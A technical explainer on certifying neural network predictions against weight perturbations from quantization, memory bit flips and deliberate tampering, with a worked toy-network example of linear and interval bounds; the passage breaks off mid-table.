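# Certified robustness of neural networks to changes in their weights

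## How stored weights change, and what a certificate promises

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, but they can change afterward while stored in a computer's memory. Engineers round them to save space, memory cells fail, and a person with access to the machine can alter them on purpose. Any such change is called a weight perturbation. Researchers who study certified robustness to weight perturbations look for proofs, called certificates, that a prediction stays the same under every weight perturbation in a stated set.

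Research on certified robustness to weight changes grew out of work on input changes. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a classifier fail, and most certification research studies how far an input can move before the prediction changes. Li, Xie and Li (2020) surveyed that field in *SoK* and benchmarked more than 20 of its methods. In the same year, Weng, Zhao and colleagues studied changes to the weights instead in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, and called their work a first step. General verification software has since begun to cover weight changes too. *NNV3* (2026) lists quantization, compression and hardware faults as sources of weight uncertainty and points to several methods that handle them.

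### A small network and its margin

Most of the methods deal with feed-forward ReLU networks, which are chains of layers. Layer $k$ multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix $W^{(k)}$ and adds a bias vector $b^{(k)}$. Every layer except the last then applies the function ReLU$(t) = \max(t, 0)$, which replaces negative entries with zero. With $K$ layers and input $x = z^{(0)}$:

$$z^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{(k)} z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}\big) \ \text{ for } k < K, \qquad f(x; W) = W^{(K)} z^{(K-1)} + b^{(K)}$$

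The entries of $f$ are the logits, one raw score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. Many networks then turn logits into probabilities, but that step keeps their order, so proofs need not include it. The margin of the predicted class $c$ over a rival class $j$ is $f_c - f_j$. The prediction holds as long as the margin over every rival stays positive.

One tiny network will serve for worked examples throughout. It has two layers, no biases, three hidden neurons and two classes, A and B:

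| Layer | Row | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | neuron 1 | (1, 1) |
| First | neuron 2 | (0.6, −0.4) |
| First | neuron 3 | (−1.5, −1.5) |
| Second | class A | (1, 1, −5) |
| Second | class B | (0, 1, 0) |

On the input (1, 1), the first layer produces 2, 0.2 and −3, which the ReLU turns into 2, 0.2 and 0. The logit of A is 2 + 0.2 − 0 = 2.2 and the logit of B is 0.2, so the network predicts A with a margin of 2. Neuron 2 adds the same amount to both logits, so it doesn't affect the margin while the second layer keeps its original weights. Neuron 3 outputs zero here, but its weight into A is −5, so a perturbation that made its output positive would lower A's logit by five times that output.

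### Where weight perturbations come from

Rounding is the most common reason stored weights change. Training usually uses 32-bit floating-point weights, which are often too demanding for small devices. Quantization uses fewer bits by storing each weight as a whole-number multiple of a fixed step. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Tesla driving chip that keeps all its network weights as 8-bit integers. In the scheme the paper adopts, the step for a layer is the largest absolute value among its weights and biases, divided by $2^{Q-1} - 1$, where $Q$ is the number of bits. For 8 bits the divisor is 127. If the largest absolute value in a layer is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and a weight of 0.853 is stored as the integer 85, which the network reads as 0.85. Rounding to the nearest multiple changes a weight by at most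 half a step. Some implementations cut off the fraction instead, and then the error can approach a whole step.

Computers store such signed integers in two's complement. The lower seven of the eight bits have the place values 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, as in ordinary binary, but the top bit, the sign bit, counts for −128. The integer 85 is 01010101, that is 64 + 16 + 4 + 1. A bit flip changes one stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and its effect depends entirely on which bit it hits:

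| Place value of the flipped bit | Integer after the flip | Weight, at a step of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 87 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 93 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 69 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 117 | 1.17 |
| 64 | 21 | 0.21 |
| −128 (sign bit) | −43 | −0.43 |

Zhang and colleagues open their paper with the example in the last row. Flipping the sign bit always moves the weight by 128 steps, 256 times the largest error from rounding to the nearest step.

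Bits can flip when the supply voltage is lowered. Specialised chips for neural networks keep weights in fast on-chip memory (SRAM), whose power draw varies with the square of the supply voltage, so lowering the voltage saves power. Below a certain voltage, however, some cells begin to fail because of small differences in manufacturing. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020) reports that the error rate rises exponentially as the voltage falls further. A network that could tolerate errors in 1% of its bits would let the memory run on roughly 30% less energy. Standard error-correcting codes are of limited help at that rate, because they repair only one wrong bit per 64-bit word and 13.5% of words would contain two or more. An attacker who controls the voltage can cause the same errors on purpose.

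Other flips come from disturbance between neighbouring memory cells. A computer's main memory (DRAM) holds each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory controller refreshes every row of cells at least once every 64 milliseconds. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that when a program repeatedly opens the same row, cells in nearby rows leak faster, and some lose their bit before the next refresh. They produced such errors in 110 of 129 memory modules, with as few as 139,000 accesses. Their program needed no special privileges and wrote nothing to memory. This technique is now called Rowhammer, and later generations of memory are easier to disturb. *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021) cites figures of 10,000 row openings to flip a bit in DDR4 memory and 4,800 in LPDDR4, its low-power variant.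 *GPUHammer* (2025) describes using Rowhammer to corrupt network weights in a graphics processor's memory.

Finally, someone who can write to the stored model can change its weights directly, without relying on a physical effect. Stutz and colleagues point to earlier work in which researchers edited weights by hand to install backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Weng and colleagues were partly motivated by the fault sneaking attack, which slightly changes a layer's weights so that the network mislabels chosen images but labels the rest as before. Edits of this kind have no natural size limit, unlike rounding error, which is limited by the step size.

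### The sets a certificate can cover

A certificate always refers to a stated set of perturbations, and four descriptions of the possible changes recur in the literature.

The commonest is the ε-box, which contains every weight matrix whose entries each differ from the original by at most ε:

$$\{\hat W : |\hat W_{i,j} - W_{i,j}| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for all } i, j\}$$

The box can apply to a single layer, with the others held at their original values, or to all layers at once. In the example network, the box is a six-dimensional cube for the first layer and a twelve-dimensional cube for the whole network, with one dimension per weight. Weng and colleagues mostly use one ε for all layers. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) gives each layer its own ε. Rounding to nearest fits the ε-box exactly,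 with ε equal to half a step.

Convolutional layers, which are standard in image recognition, store a weight once and use it at many places in the computation. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) therefore treats each stored parameter as one uncertain entry, so a fault changes the weight everywhere the network uses it. A proof that let each use change independently would still be valid, since it would cover all the real cases. But it would also have to cover many impossible ones, so it might fail where a proof about stored parameters would succeed.

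The ℓ2 ball limits the total change instead. It contains all weight vectors whose Euclidean distance from the original (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is at most some radius $r$. In a network with a million weights, one weight can move by $r$ if the others stay fixed, or every weight can move by $r/1000$. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses this ball to certify watermarks. An owner watermarks a network by training it to give prearranged answers to certain trigger inputs, as proof of ownership. The certificate bounds how much of that behaviour a thief can remove by moving the weights within the ball.

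For bit flips, Zhang and colleagues define the set of possible changes by two numbers, $m$ and $n$. An attacker may choose any $m$ parameters and flip up to $n$ bits in each. The set is finite but grows fast. If the example network stored its 12 weights in 8 bits each, a single flip could produce 96 different networks, and single flips in two weights could produce 4,224. Zhang and colleagues use $m = 1$ by default, arguing that the usual Rowhammer tools can flip only one bit and that one well-chosen flip is on average enough to attack a quantized network successfully.

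An ε-box wide enough to cover bit flips is too wide to be useful. The largest weight in a layer is 127 steps from zero, and flipping a weight's sign bit moves it by 128 steps, so a box that covers sign flips also contains the layer with every weight set to zero. In a network without biases, that layer makes all the logits zero, so the margin is zero too, and no such network can be certified over the box, however robust it is. A proof over the set of single bit flips has a real chance of succeeding, because each flip changes only one weight.

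For low-voltage errors, one can hope to prove only that failures are rare. Stutz and colleagues model these errors by assuming that each stored bit flips independently with probability $p$. At $p$ = 1%, a network with a million 8-bit weights would have about 80,000 flipped bits, far more than the handful that a worst-case analysis of bit flips can cover. Every pattern of flips also has some chance of occurring, including the ones that ruin the network, so a certificate that covered all of them would have to cover every possible setting of the bits. The independence assumption is a simplification, and Stutz and colleagues show measurements from one chip on which the faulty cells line up along columns.

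### The certification problem

Fix an input $x$ with predicted class $c$, and choose a set $S$ of weights. Weng and colleagues state the problem as a search for the worst margin in the set:

$$\min_{\hat W \in S} \Big( f_c(x; \hat W) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x; \hat W) \Big)$$

If the minimum is positive, class $c$ scores higher than every other class for all weights in $S$, so the certificate holds. Weng and colleagues let $c$ be the true label of the input, so they never certify an example that the original network misclassifies.

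The input in this problem is fixed and clean. Certification against altered inputs, as Li and colleagues formulate it, minimises the same margin but fixes the weights and lets the input range over a small ball. Neither guarantee implies the other. A certificate against weight perturbations holds for one input, such as a photograph, and does not cover other photographs or an altered copy of the same one. Describing a whole network therefore requires running the method on many inputs and summarising the results. Some methods cover both kinds of change together, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, which checks bit flips over a whole region of inputs.

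Weights are also harder to handle than inputs because changes in different layers can multiply each other. Suppose that in the example network a change in the first layer turns the hidden value 2 into $2 + \eta$, and the weight of 1 that carries it to class A becomes $1 + \delta$. The contribution to the logit is then $(1 + \delta)(2 + \eta)$, which includes the product of unknowns $\delta\eta$. No such products arise when only the input varies, because the weights are constants. They don't arise when only one layer changes either, so the single-layer case is the natural place to start.

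A larger ε-box contains every smaller one, so there is a threshold value of ε, the true tolerance, below which no weights in the box change the prediction and above which some do. A method's certified radius is the largest ε it can certify, which is at most the true tolerance.

### Attacks from above, certificates from below

An attack searches for a setting of the weights that changes the prediction. One common attack, weight PGD, moves the weights step by step along the gradient to raise the loss, while keeping them inside the ε-box. If it finds such a setting, the true tolerance is smaller than the change it made. A certificate instead gives a lower bound on the tolerance. The second layer of the example network illustrates both methods.

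Leave the first layer alone, so that the hidden values remain 2, 0.2 and 0. Subtract 0.5 from each of A's weights and add 0.5 to each of B's. The logits become 1.1 and 1.3, and the network predicts B. The true tolerance of this layer is therefore below 0.5. Now take a box with ε = 0.4. The hidden values add up to 2.2, so changes of at most 0.4 per weight can lower A's logit by at most 0.88 and raise B's by at most 0.88. The margin is at least 2 − 1.76 = 0.24 for every matrix in the box, including all those that nobody has tried. The true tolerance lies between 0.4 and 0.5. (In this easy case one can find it exactly: it is 2/4.4, or about 0.455.)

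A failed attack is much less conclusive, because bad weights may not exist or the search may have missed them. For example, an attacker who changed only A's first weight would have to move it by 1 to reach a tie, and might conclude that the layer tolerates changes twice as large as it actually does. A failure to certify is just as ambiguous, because the network may be fragile or the bound may be too loose to prove that it is robust.

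A method is sound if it never certifies a network that can fail, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every network that cannot fail. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give essentially these definitions, and *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a complete method to deliver a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Szász and colleagues observe that a program that runs an attack and answers "safe" whenever the attack finds no failure is complete, because no attack can succeed on a network that cannot fail. But the program is not sound, so its answers are useless as certificates. The hand calculation above is sound. Probabilistic methods relax soundness. They may certify a network that can fail, but only with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%.

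Verification that is both sound and complete is computationally hard. For altered inputs the problem is NP-complete, and Li and colleagues cite a stronger result: unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a certified radius within any constant fraction of the true one. The problem looks no easier for altered weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is safe when each stored parameter can vary within an interval is ∀ℝ-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities holds for all real numbers. Many practical methods are therefore incomplete and certify a radius below the true tolerance.

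Even a sound method usually proves something about an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. Real hardware rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In double precision with downward rounding, evaluating $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ from left to right gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in response, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs that these networks produced in deployment. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error is bounded, as a solution. Storing the weights as integers does not by itself make the arithmetic fixed-point. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues verify, the network converts the integers back before use and does the rest of its arithmetic in floating point.

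## Linear bounds when one layer is perturbed

When only one layer of a network changes, the layers before it compute the same values as before, so the perturbed layer's input is fixed. Its pre-activations (the values it passes to the ReLU) are therefore linear functions of its weights. Weng and colleagues use this fact to bound each logit above and below by linear functions of the perturbed weights. A short formula gives the extremes of those functions over the ε-box.

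The method is adapted from Fast-Lin, which bounds the logits of a network whose input varies while its weights stay fixed. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which introduced Fast-Lin, reports that Fast-Lin runs at least a hundred times faster than methods based on linear programming and gives bounds of similar quality. Each layer requires about as much computation as the matrix products in an ordinary evaluation of the network.

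We call the perturbed layer $N$ and its fixed input $z$. In the example network we perturb only the first layer, so $z$ is the network's input (1, 1) and the second layer keeps its original weights.

### The range of each pre-activation

Let $y_r$ be the original pre-activation of neuron $r$ in the perturbed layer, and $\hat y_r$ its value after the change. Each weight can move by at most ε, and the network multiplies it by the matching entry of $z$. The sum can therefore move by at most ε times the sum of the absolute entries of $z$, which is the norm $\|z\|_1$:

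$$l_r = y_r - \varepsilon \|z\|_1, \qquad u_r = y_r + \varepsilon \|z\|_1$$

These limits are exact. A neuron reaches its upper limit when every weight that multiplies a positive input rises by ε and every weight that multiplies a negative input falls by ε. Each neuron has its own row of weights, so all neurons in the layer can reach their limits at the same time, in any combination of upper and lower.

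In the example $\|z\|_1$ is 2, so each pre-activation can move by 2ε. At ε = 0.3 the ranges are:

| Neuron | Original pre-activation | Range at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| 3 | −3 | −3.6 to −2.4 |

The formula also implies that even a very small ε can matter in a large network. If a layer receives 1,000 inputs with an average absolute value of 0.5, then $\|z\|_1$ is 500, and changing each weight by 0.001 can move every pre-activation by 0.5.

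Weng and colleagues also prove their theorem when the change to each row of weights has a $p$-norm of at most ε, instead of limiting each entry. Hölder's inequality then bounds the shift by $\varepsilon\|z\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The ε-box is the case $p = \infty$, which gives $q = 1$. With $p = 2$, each row can move within its own Euclidean ball, and $\|z\|_2$ replaces $\|z\|_1$.

### Two lines around each ReLU

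The pre-activations depend linearly on the weights, but the ReLU bends at zero. Linear relaxation gets around the bend by replacing the ReLU with two straight lines that enclose it over the range from $l$ to $u$. Weng and colleagues use these lines, where $t$ stands for the pre-activation:

| State of the neuron | Range | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | $l \ge 0$ | $t$ | $t$ |
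| Inactive | $u \le 0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Undecided | $l < 0 < u$ | $\alpha t$ | $\alpha (t - l)$ |

The slope is $\alpha = u/(u - l)$. The lower line has an offset of zero, and the upper line has an offset of $-\alpha l$, which is positive because $l$ is negative.

For an active or inactive neuron, both lines coincide with the ReLU over the whole range, so the replacement is exact. For an undecided neuron, the upper line touches the ReLU at both ends of the range, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. At ε = 0.3, neuron 2 of the example is undecided, and both lines have slope 0.8/1.2, or two thirds. At the bottom of its range, the ReLU and the upper line are both 0, while the lower line is about −0.27. At the top, the ReLU and the upper line are both 0.8, and the lower line is about 0.53.

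The number of undecided neurons depends on ε. In the example, neuron 2 becomes undecided once ε exceeds 0.1, neuron 1 once it exceeds 1, and neuron 3 once it exceeds 1.5. When ε is below 0.1, every line coincides with its ReLU.

### Working back from the logits

Computing a lower bound on the logit of the predicted class $c$ starts at the output, where the logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden values. If the weight on a hidden value is positive, a smaller value lowers the logit, so the bound replaces the ReLU with its lower line. If the weight is negative, a larger value lowers the logit, so the bound uses the upper line. This gives a linear function of the last hidden layer's pre-activations that never exceeds the true logit.

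Those pre-activations are themselves weighted sums of hidden values one layer earlier. Substitute these sums, collect the coefficients, and choose lines again according to the new signs. Each round can only lower the bound, so it stays valid. When the substitution reaches layer $N$, it has produced an inequality of the form

$$f_c(\hat W) \ \ge\ \sum_r a_r \hat y_r + d$$

The $a_r$ are the collected coefficients, and $d$ combines the offsets of the lines and the biases. The right-hand side is linear in the perturbed weights because each $\hat y_r$ is. Swapping the upper and lower lines in the same procedure gives an upper bound on a rival's logit.

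The lines for the layers after $N$ also depend on ranges. The method finds these ranges by treating each neuron in those layers as an output and substituting back to layer $N$. It does this one layer at a time, starting with $N+1$, because each layer's ranges are used to compute the next layer's.

Interval bound propagation is much simpler than substitution. It passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron forward through the network, layer by layer, but it does not record which values depend on each other. Suppose that a hidden value $h$ lies between 1 and 3, that the next layer computes $2h$ and $h$, and that the margin is the first minus the second. Intervals put $2h$ between 2 and 6 and $h$ between 1 and 3, so they guarantee only that the margin is at least 2 − 3 = −1. Substitution gives $2h - h = h$, which is at least 1. *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp*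 (2021) describes the bounds of the linear approach as typically tighter than those of intervals because the linear approach keeps linear bounds on the whole network as an intermediate step.

### The search for the largest ε

The lower bound on the logit is a weighted sum of the perturbed weights, in which the weight in row $r$ and column $i$ has the coefficient $a_r z_i$. To make the sum as small as possible within the ε-box, move each weight by ε against the sign of its coefficient. The total reduction is ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, and this sum factors neatly:

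$$\min_{\hat W} \Big( \sum_r a_r \hat y_r + d \Big) = \sum_r a_r y_r + d - \varepsilon \|a\|_1 \|z\|_1$$

The upper bound for a rival class adds the last term instead of subtracting it. With a row-wise $p$-norm, $\|z\|_q$ again replaces $\|z\|_1$. The certificate holds at this ε if the lower bound for class $c$ exceeds the upper bound for every rival class.

At ε = 0.3, the lower bound for class A in the example has coefficients 1, 2/3 and 0, and its offset is zero. With the original weights, it equals 2 + (2/3) × 0.2, or about 2.13. Perturbing the weights can lower this by at most 0.3 × 5/3 × 2 = 1, to 1.13. The upper bound for class B has one nonzero coefficient, 2/3 on neuron 2, and an offset of 0.27, which gives 0.8 in the worst case. Since 1.13 exceeds 0.8, no change of up to 0.3 in the first-layer weights can alter the prediction.

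To find the largest ε that passes, Weng and colleagues use bisection. They keep one value that passes and one that fails, test the value halfway between, and repeat. In the example the search runs like this:

| ε | Lower bound for A | Upper bound for B | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.133 | 0.800 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.825 | 1.000 | no |
| 0.35 | 0.979 | 0.900 | yes |
| 0.375 | 0.902 | 0.950 | no |
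| 0.3625 | 0.940 | 0.925 | yes |

Each test halves the remaining gap, so ten tests narrow it by a factor of about a thousand. Here the search converges on the positive solution of $5\varepsilon^2 - 1.8\varepsilon - 0.01 = 0$, which is about 0.365. Weng and colleagues justify bisection by observing that the lower bound falls and the upper bound rises as ε grows. The certificate would be valid even if the bounds didn't move this way, because the search returns a value that has passed the test.

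The same procedure bounds the pre-activations when a second layer changes too, but Weng and colleagues then need intervals to handle the products of unknowns. They also use the radii to limit rounding when quantizing a network.

### Why the certified radius is too small

The true tolerance in the example is 1. Neuron 2 cancels out, so the margin is the output of neuron 1 minus five times the output of neuron 3. Neuron 3 outputs zero until ε reaches 1.5, so until then the margin equals the output of neuron 1. The smallest output of neuron 1 is 2 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 1, when both of its weights can be zero and the classes tie. The method certifies just over a third of the true tolerance.

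Most of the loss comes from bounding the two logits separately. We get the lower bound for A by setting neuron 2 as low as possible and the upper bound for B by setting it as high as possible, but no single network can have both values. Intervals give the exact minimum and maximum of each logit here. Even if we use these instead of the lines, A can fall to 2 − 2ε and B can rise to 0.2 + 2ε, so the two meet at ε = 0.45.

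The parallel lines account for the rest of the loss, from 0.45 down to 0.365. At ε = 0.365, the lower line for neuron 2 reaches about −0.34, and A's bound falls by that amount even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. A horizontal lower line at zero would restore 0.45. *SingleProp* notes that CROWN, a later extension of Fast-Lin, lets the upper and lower lines have different slopes, which allows this choice. Weng and colleagues also include two slopes in their formulas, but set them equal for the ReLU.

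Both losses disappear if we bound the difference between the logits directly. We subtract the row of output weights for B from the row for A and use the result, (1, 0, −5), as the weights of a single output. Neuron 2 has a coefficient of zero, so we don't need to replace it with a line. The lower bound on the margin is 2 − 2ε, so the certified radius is 1.

| Method | Certified radius |
|---|---|
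| Separate logits, parallel lines | about 0.365 |
| Separate logits, intervals | 0.45 |
| Difference of logits, either way | 1 |

Intervals do at least as well as lines in this table because only one ReLU layer follows the perturbed weights. Each hidden neuron has its own row of weights, so all the neurons can take their worst values together, and interval arithmetic gives the exact minimum of the margin. Linear bounds help when further layers combine hidden values that depend on the same weights, as in the example with $2h$ and $h$. Even when we bound the difference, the parallel lower line would make the linear bound loose again if neuron 2 had a positive coefficient in the margin.

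When the output layer changes, the method is exact. No ReLU follows, and each class has its own row of weights, so one logit can fall by the maximum amount while the other rises by the maximum amount. The tolerance against a given rival is then the margin divided by $2\|z\|_1$. With hidden values of 2, 0.2 and 0 and a margin of 2, this gives 2/4.4, or about 0.455, the value found earlier for the second layer of the example.

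### The fault sneaking attack

Weng and colleagues compared the certified radii with the fault sneaking attack to see how the radii relate to harmful changes. In *Fault Sneaking Attack*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) treat the attack as an optimisation problem in which they look for a small parameter change that relabels the chosen images. The change must also leave the labels of other images alone, since a general fall in accuracy would reveal the tampering. They measure the change either by the number of parameters altered or by its Euclidean size.

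Requiring other images to keep their labels has a large effect on accuracy. Zhao and colleagues started from a network with 99.5% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy fell only to 98.7% when they changed the label of 1 image and required 999 others to keep theirs, but it fell to 29.7% when they changed the labels of 16 images and protected just 34. When they modified only the last layer, they could reliably relabel only about ten images, however many they aimed for.

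The size of the resulting change depends on what the attack minimises. In one MNIST test, the version that minimised the number of changed parameters altered 1,026 of them, while the version that minimised Euclidean size altered 1,431. The first version's change was more than twice as large in Euclidean terms. Neither version minimises the largest change to any single weight, which is what the ε-box limits.

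Weng and colleagues ran the attack on fully connected networks with ten layers, trained on four sets of images: MNIST, MNIST-Fashion (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). They attacked each of the last four layers and recorded the largest change to any weight, alongside the certified radius for the same layer:

| Images | Quantity | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
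|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | certified radius | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0003 | 0.0083 |
| | attack | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.073 |
| MNIST-Fashion | certified radius | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.00033 | 0.0117 |
| | attack | 0.025 | 0.0306 | 0.0351 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | certified radius | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0008 | 0.035 |
| | attack | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.102 |
| CIFAR-10 | certified radius | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0007 | 0.027 |
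| | attack | 0.036 | 0.04 | 0.056 | 0.15 |

The attacks lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points on MNIST and 5 to 6.5 on CIFAR-10, so they were not perfectly stealthy. The original network was only 56.7% accurate on CIFAR-10.

### Are shallower layers more vulnerable?

Both quantities shrink towards the shallower layers, and Weng and colleagues conclude that shallower layers are more vulnerable to the attack. But they also attribute the smaller radii to the linear bounds, which get looser as they pass through more layers. If that is the cause, the decrease in the radii is a product of the method rather than a property of the network.

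The two trends agree in direction but differ greatly in size. On MNIST, the radius falls about 4,000-fold from layer 10 to layer 7, while the attack's change falls less than twofold. On the other datasets, the radius falls roughly 6,000- to 9,000-fold, and the attack's change falls a little over fourfold. Among the three hidden layers, the radius falls by a factor of 150 to 200, and the attack's change by a factor of at most 1.6.

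At the output layer the certified radius is the true tolerance, so a loose bound can't explain the gap there. On MNIST the attack's change at layer 10 is still about nine times the certified radius, and on SVHN about three times. The attack has to preserve other predictions and doesn't minimise the largest change, so there is no reason to expect it to come close to the tolerance of a single image. The images may also differ in how easily they change class.

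At layer 7 on MNIST, the attack's change is about 21,000 times the certified radius. For an image that the attack relabels, the true tolerance is known only to lie between the two. If the attack overshot the tolerance ninefold there too, the tolerance would be near 0.005 and the certified radius more than 2,000 times too small, but the overshoot could be quite different in a hidden layer. Weight PGD aimed at one image, without the requirement to preserve predictions on the others, would give a much better upper limit.

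The bounds of Weng and colleagues are considerably looser than those of a later method, *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). *ModelStar* describes the possible outputs of the perturbed layer as a centre point plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by an unknown with known limits. Later layers transform the directions but keep the same unknowns, so the method can track dependencies between neurons. Linear programs then check whether any rival class could tie or win. Zubair and colleagues could not find Weng and colleagues' code, so they reimplemented the earlier method and ran both on a six-layer MNIST network.

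They measured ε as a share of the layer's weight range, the difference between its largest and smallest weight. On this scale, the largest rounding error of 8-bit storage is about 0.2%. With the whole first layer perturbed by 0.03%, ModelStar certified 189 of 200 images and the older bound 52. A comparison in the software's documentation, VeriVITAL's *Weight Perturbation (ModelStar)*, covers later layers:

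| Perturbed layer | ReLU layers after it | ε, share of weight range | ModelStar | Bound of Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.03% | 94.5% | 26% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2% | 69% | 13% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2% | 92% | 41% |
| 6 (output) | 0 | 1% | 83% | 83% |

The two methods tie at the output layer, as expected, because no relaxation is needed there. At layer 5, ModelStar certifies 92% of the images, while the older bound certifies only 41%. Depth can't explain this gap, since only one ReLU layer follows layer 5, as in the example network. The loss must come from bounding the logits separately and from the parallel lines. However, ModelStar takes longer to run than the older bound for the later layers.

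A certification method can also make layers appear to differ in robustness. On a convolutional network tested with 20 images, ModelStar certified every image for perturbations of up to 0.2% of the weight range in the second layer, but only up to about 0.05% in the third. Zubair and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a coarser description of the possible outputs, which they used from the third layer on to save memory.

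Studies that measure sensitivity without these bounds give no consistent ranking of layers. In 2017 experiments cited by Zubair and colleagues, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman added random noise to one layer at a time and found the lower layers more sensitive. This agrees with Weng and colleagues' interpretation. However, the last layer is the easiest to attack when measured by the number of parameters that must change. To change how a network classified a single MNIST image, Zhao and colleagues had to change 222 parameters in the last fully connected layer, 5,390 in the one before it and 14,016 in the one before that.

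Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, computed the smallest change exactly for a given new output. Suppose the later layers are invertible near the current values, so that one can work out which pre-activations would produce the desired logits. For a single input, the smallest change to the layer's weights then has a Euclidean size of

$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \frac{\|\tilde y - y\|_2}{\|z\|_2}$$

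Here $\tilde y$ are the required pre-activations and $y$ the current ones. A layer is sensitive when $\tilde y$ is close to $y$ or when its input $z$ is large.

They tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. Its activation function was a variant of the ReLU that is invertible because it has a small positive slope below zero. They chose new logits that put the second-ranked class just ahead of the originally predicted one. The smallest changes that produced these logits were 0.421, 0.198, 0.151, 0.104 and 0.105, from the first layer to the last, so the later layers of this network were more sensitive. A search by training found no smaller change that altered the prediction. However, the formula gives the minimum for one particular output, and another output that also changes the class might need a smaller change.

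Evans and Tanner found a different pattern in a ten-layer network without activation functions. They retrained one layer at a time to change the label of a single point, penalizing the size of the weight change. The first layer needed the largest change and the second a much smaller one. The required change then grew gradually with depth until it dropped again at the last layer. For the language model Phi-2, they could only estimate the smallest changes needed, and these estimates again suggested that later layers are more sensitive.

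These experiments measure the size of a weight change in different ways. The ε-box lets every weight in a layer move at once, so a layer with many large inputs has a low tolerance even if no single weight is important. Euclidean size depends on how the change is spread over the layer, and a count of parameters ignores how far each one moves. A layer can therefore rank as fragile by one measure but not by another, and certified radii for ε-boxes can't establish which layer an attacker could exploit most easily.

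## Bounds when several layers are perturbed at once

Rounding the weights usually changes every layer of a network, and a low supply voltage can corrupt any bit in memory. The linear bounds for a single layer don't cover these cases, because they require knowing the changed layer's exact input. When an earlier layer changes too, that input becomes uncertain, and the logits contain products of unknown changes.

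The products remain even if no ReLU switches on or off. As long as neuron 1 of the example network stays active, it contributes $w_{A1}(w_{11}x_1 + w_{12}x_2)$ to the logit of A. This is linear in the weights of either layer alone, but quadratic when both layers vary. In general, the logits are polynomials whose degree is the number of perturbed layers. Such a polynomial is linear in each weight when the others stay fixed, so its minimum over the ε-box lies at a corner, where every weight has moved by ε up or down. The example network has 12 weights and 4,096 corners, but a network with 1,000 weights has about 10³⁰¹ corners, far too many to check.

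The effects of the changes also compound with depth. A chain of ten layers, each with a single weight of 1, maps an input of 1 to an output of 1. Changing one weight by 0.1 moves the output to 0.9 or 1.1, while changing all ten by 0.1 in the same direction moves it to about 0.35 or 2.59.

### Interval bound propagation with interval weights

Interval bound propagation can handle the products directly. Suppose that a weight $w$ lies between $w^L$ and $w^U$, and the hidden value $h$ that it multiplies lies between $h^L$ and $h^U$. The smallest and largest values of $wh$ are always among the four products of their limits, the corner products. After a ReLU, $h$ can't be negative, so the product is smallest at $w = w^L$ and largest at $w = w^U$, which leaves two candidates for each limit. Adding up the worst cases gives the limits for neuron $j$ of the next layer:

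$$l_j = b_j + \sum_i \min\big(w^L_{ji} h^L_i,\ w^L_{ji} h^U_i\big), \qquad u_j = b_j + \sum_i \max\big(w^U_{ji} h^L_i,\ w^U_{ji} h^U_i\big)$$

For the ε-box, the lower and upper limits on the weights are $w^L = w - \varepsilon$ and $w^U = w + \varepsilon$. The method then applies the ReLU to both limits on the layer's pre-activations and moves on to the next layer. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports that arithmetic on interval matrices takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary matrix operations.

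At ε = 0.2, with both layers of the example perturbed, the first layer gives these hidden values:

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |
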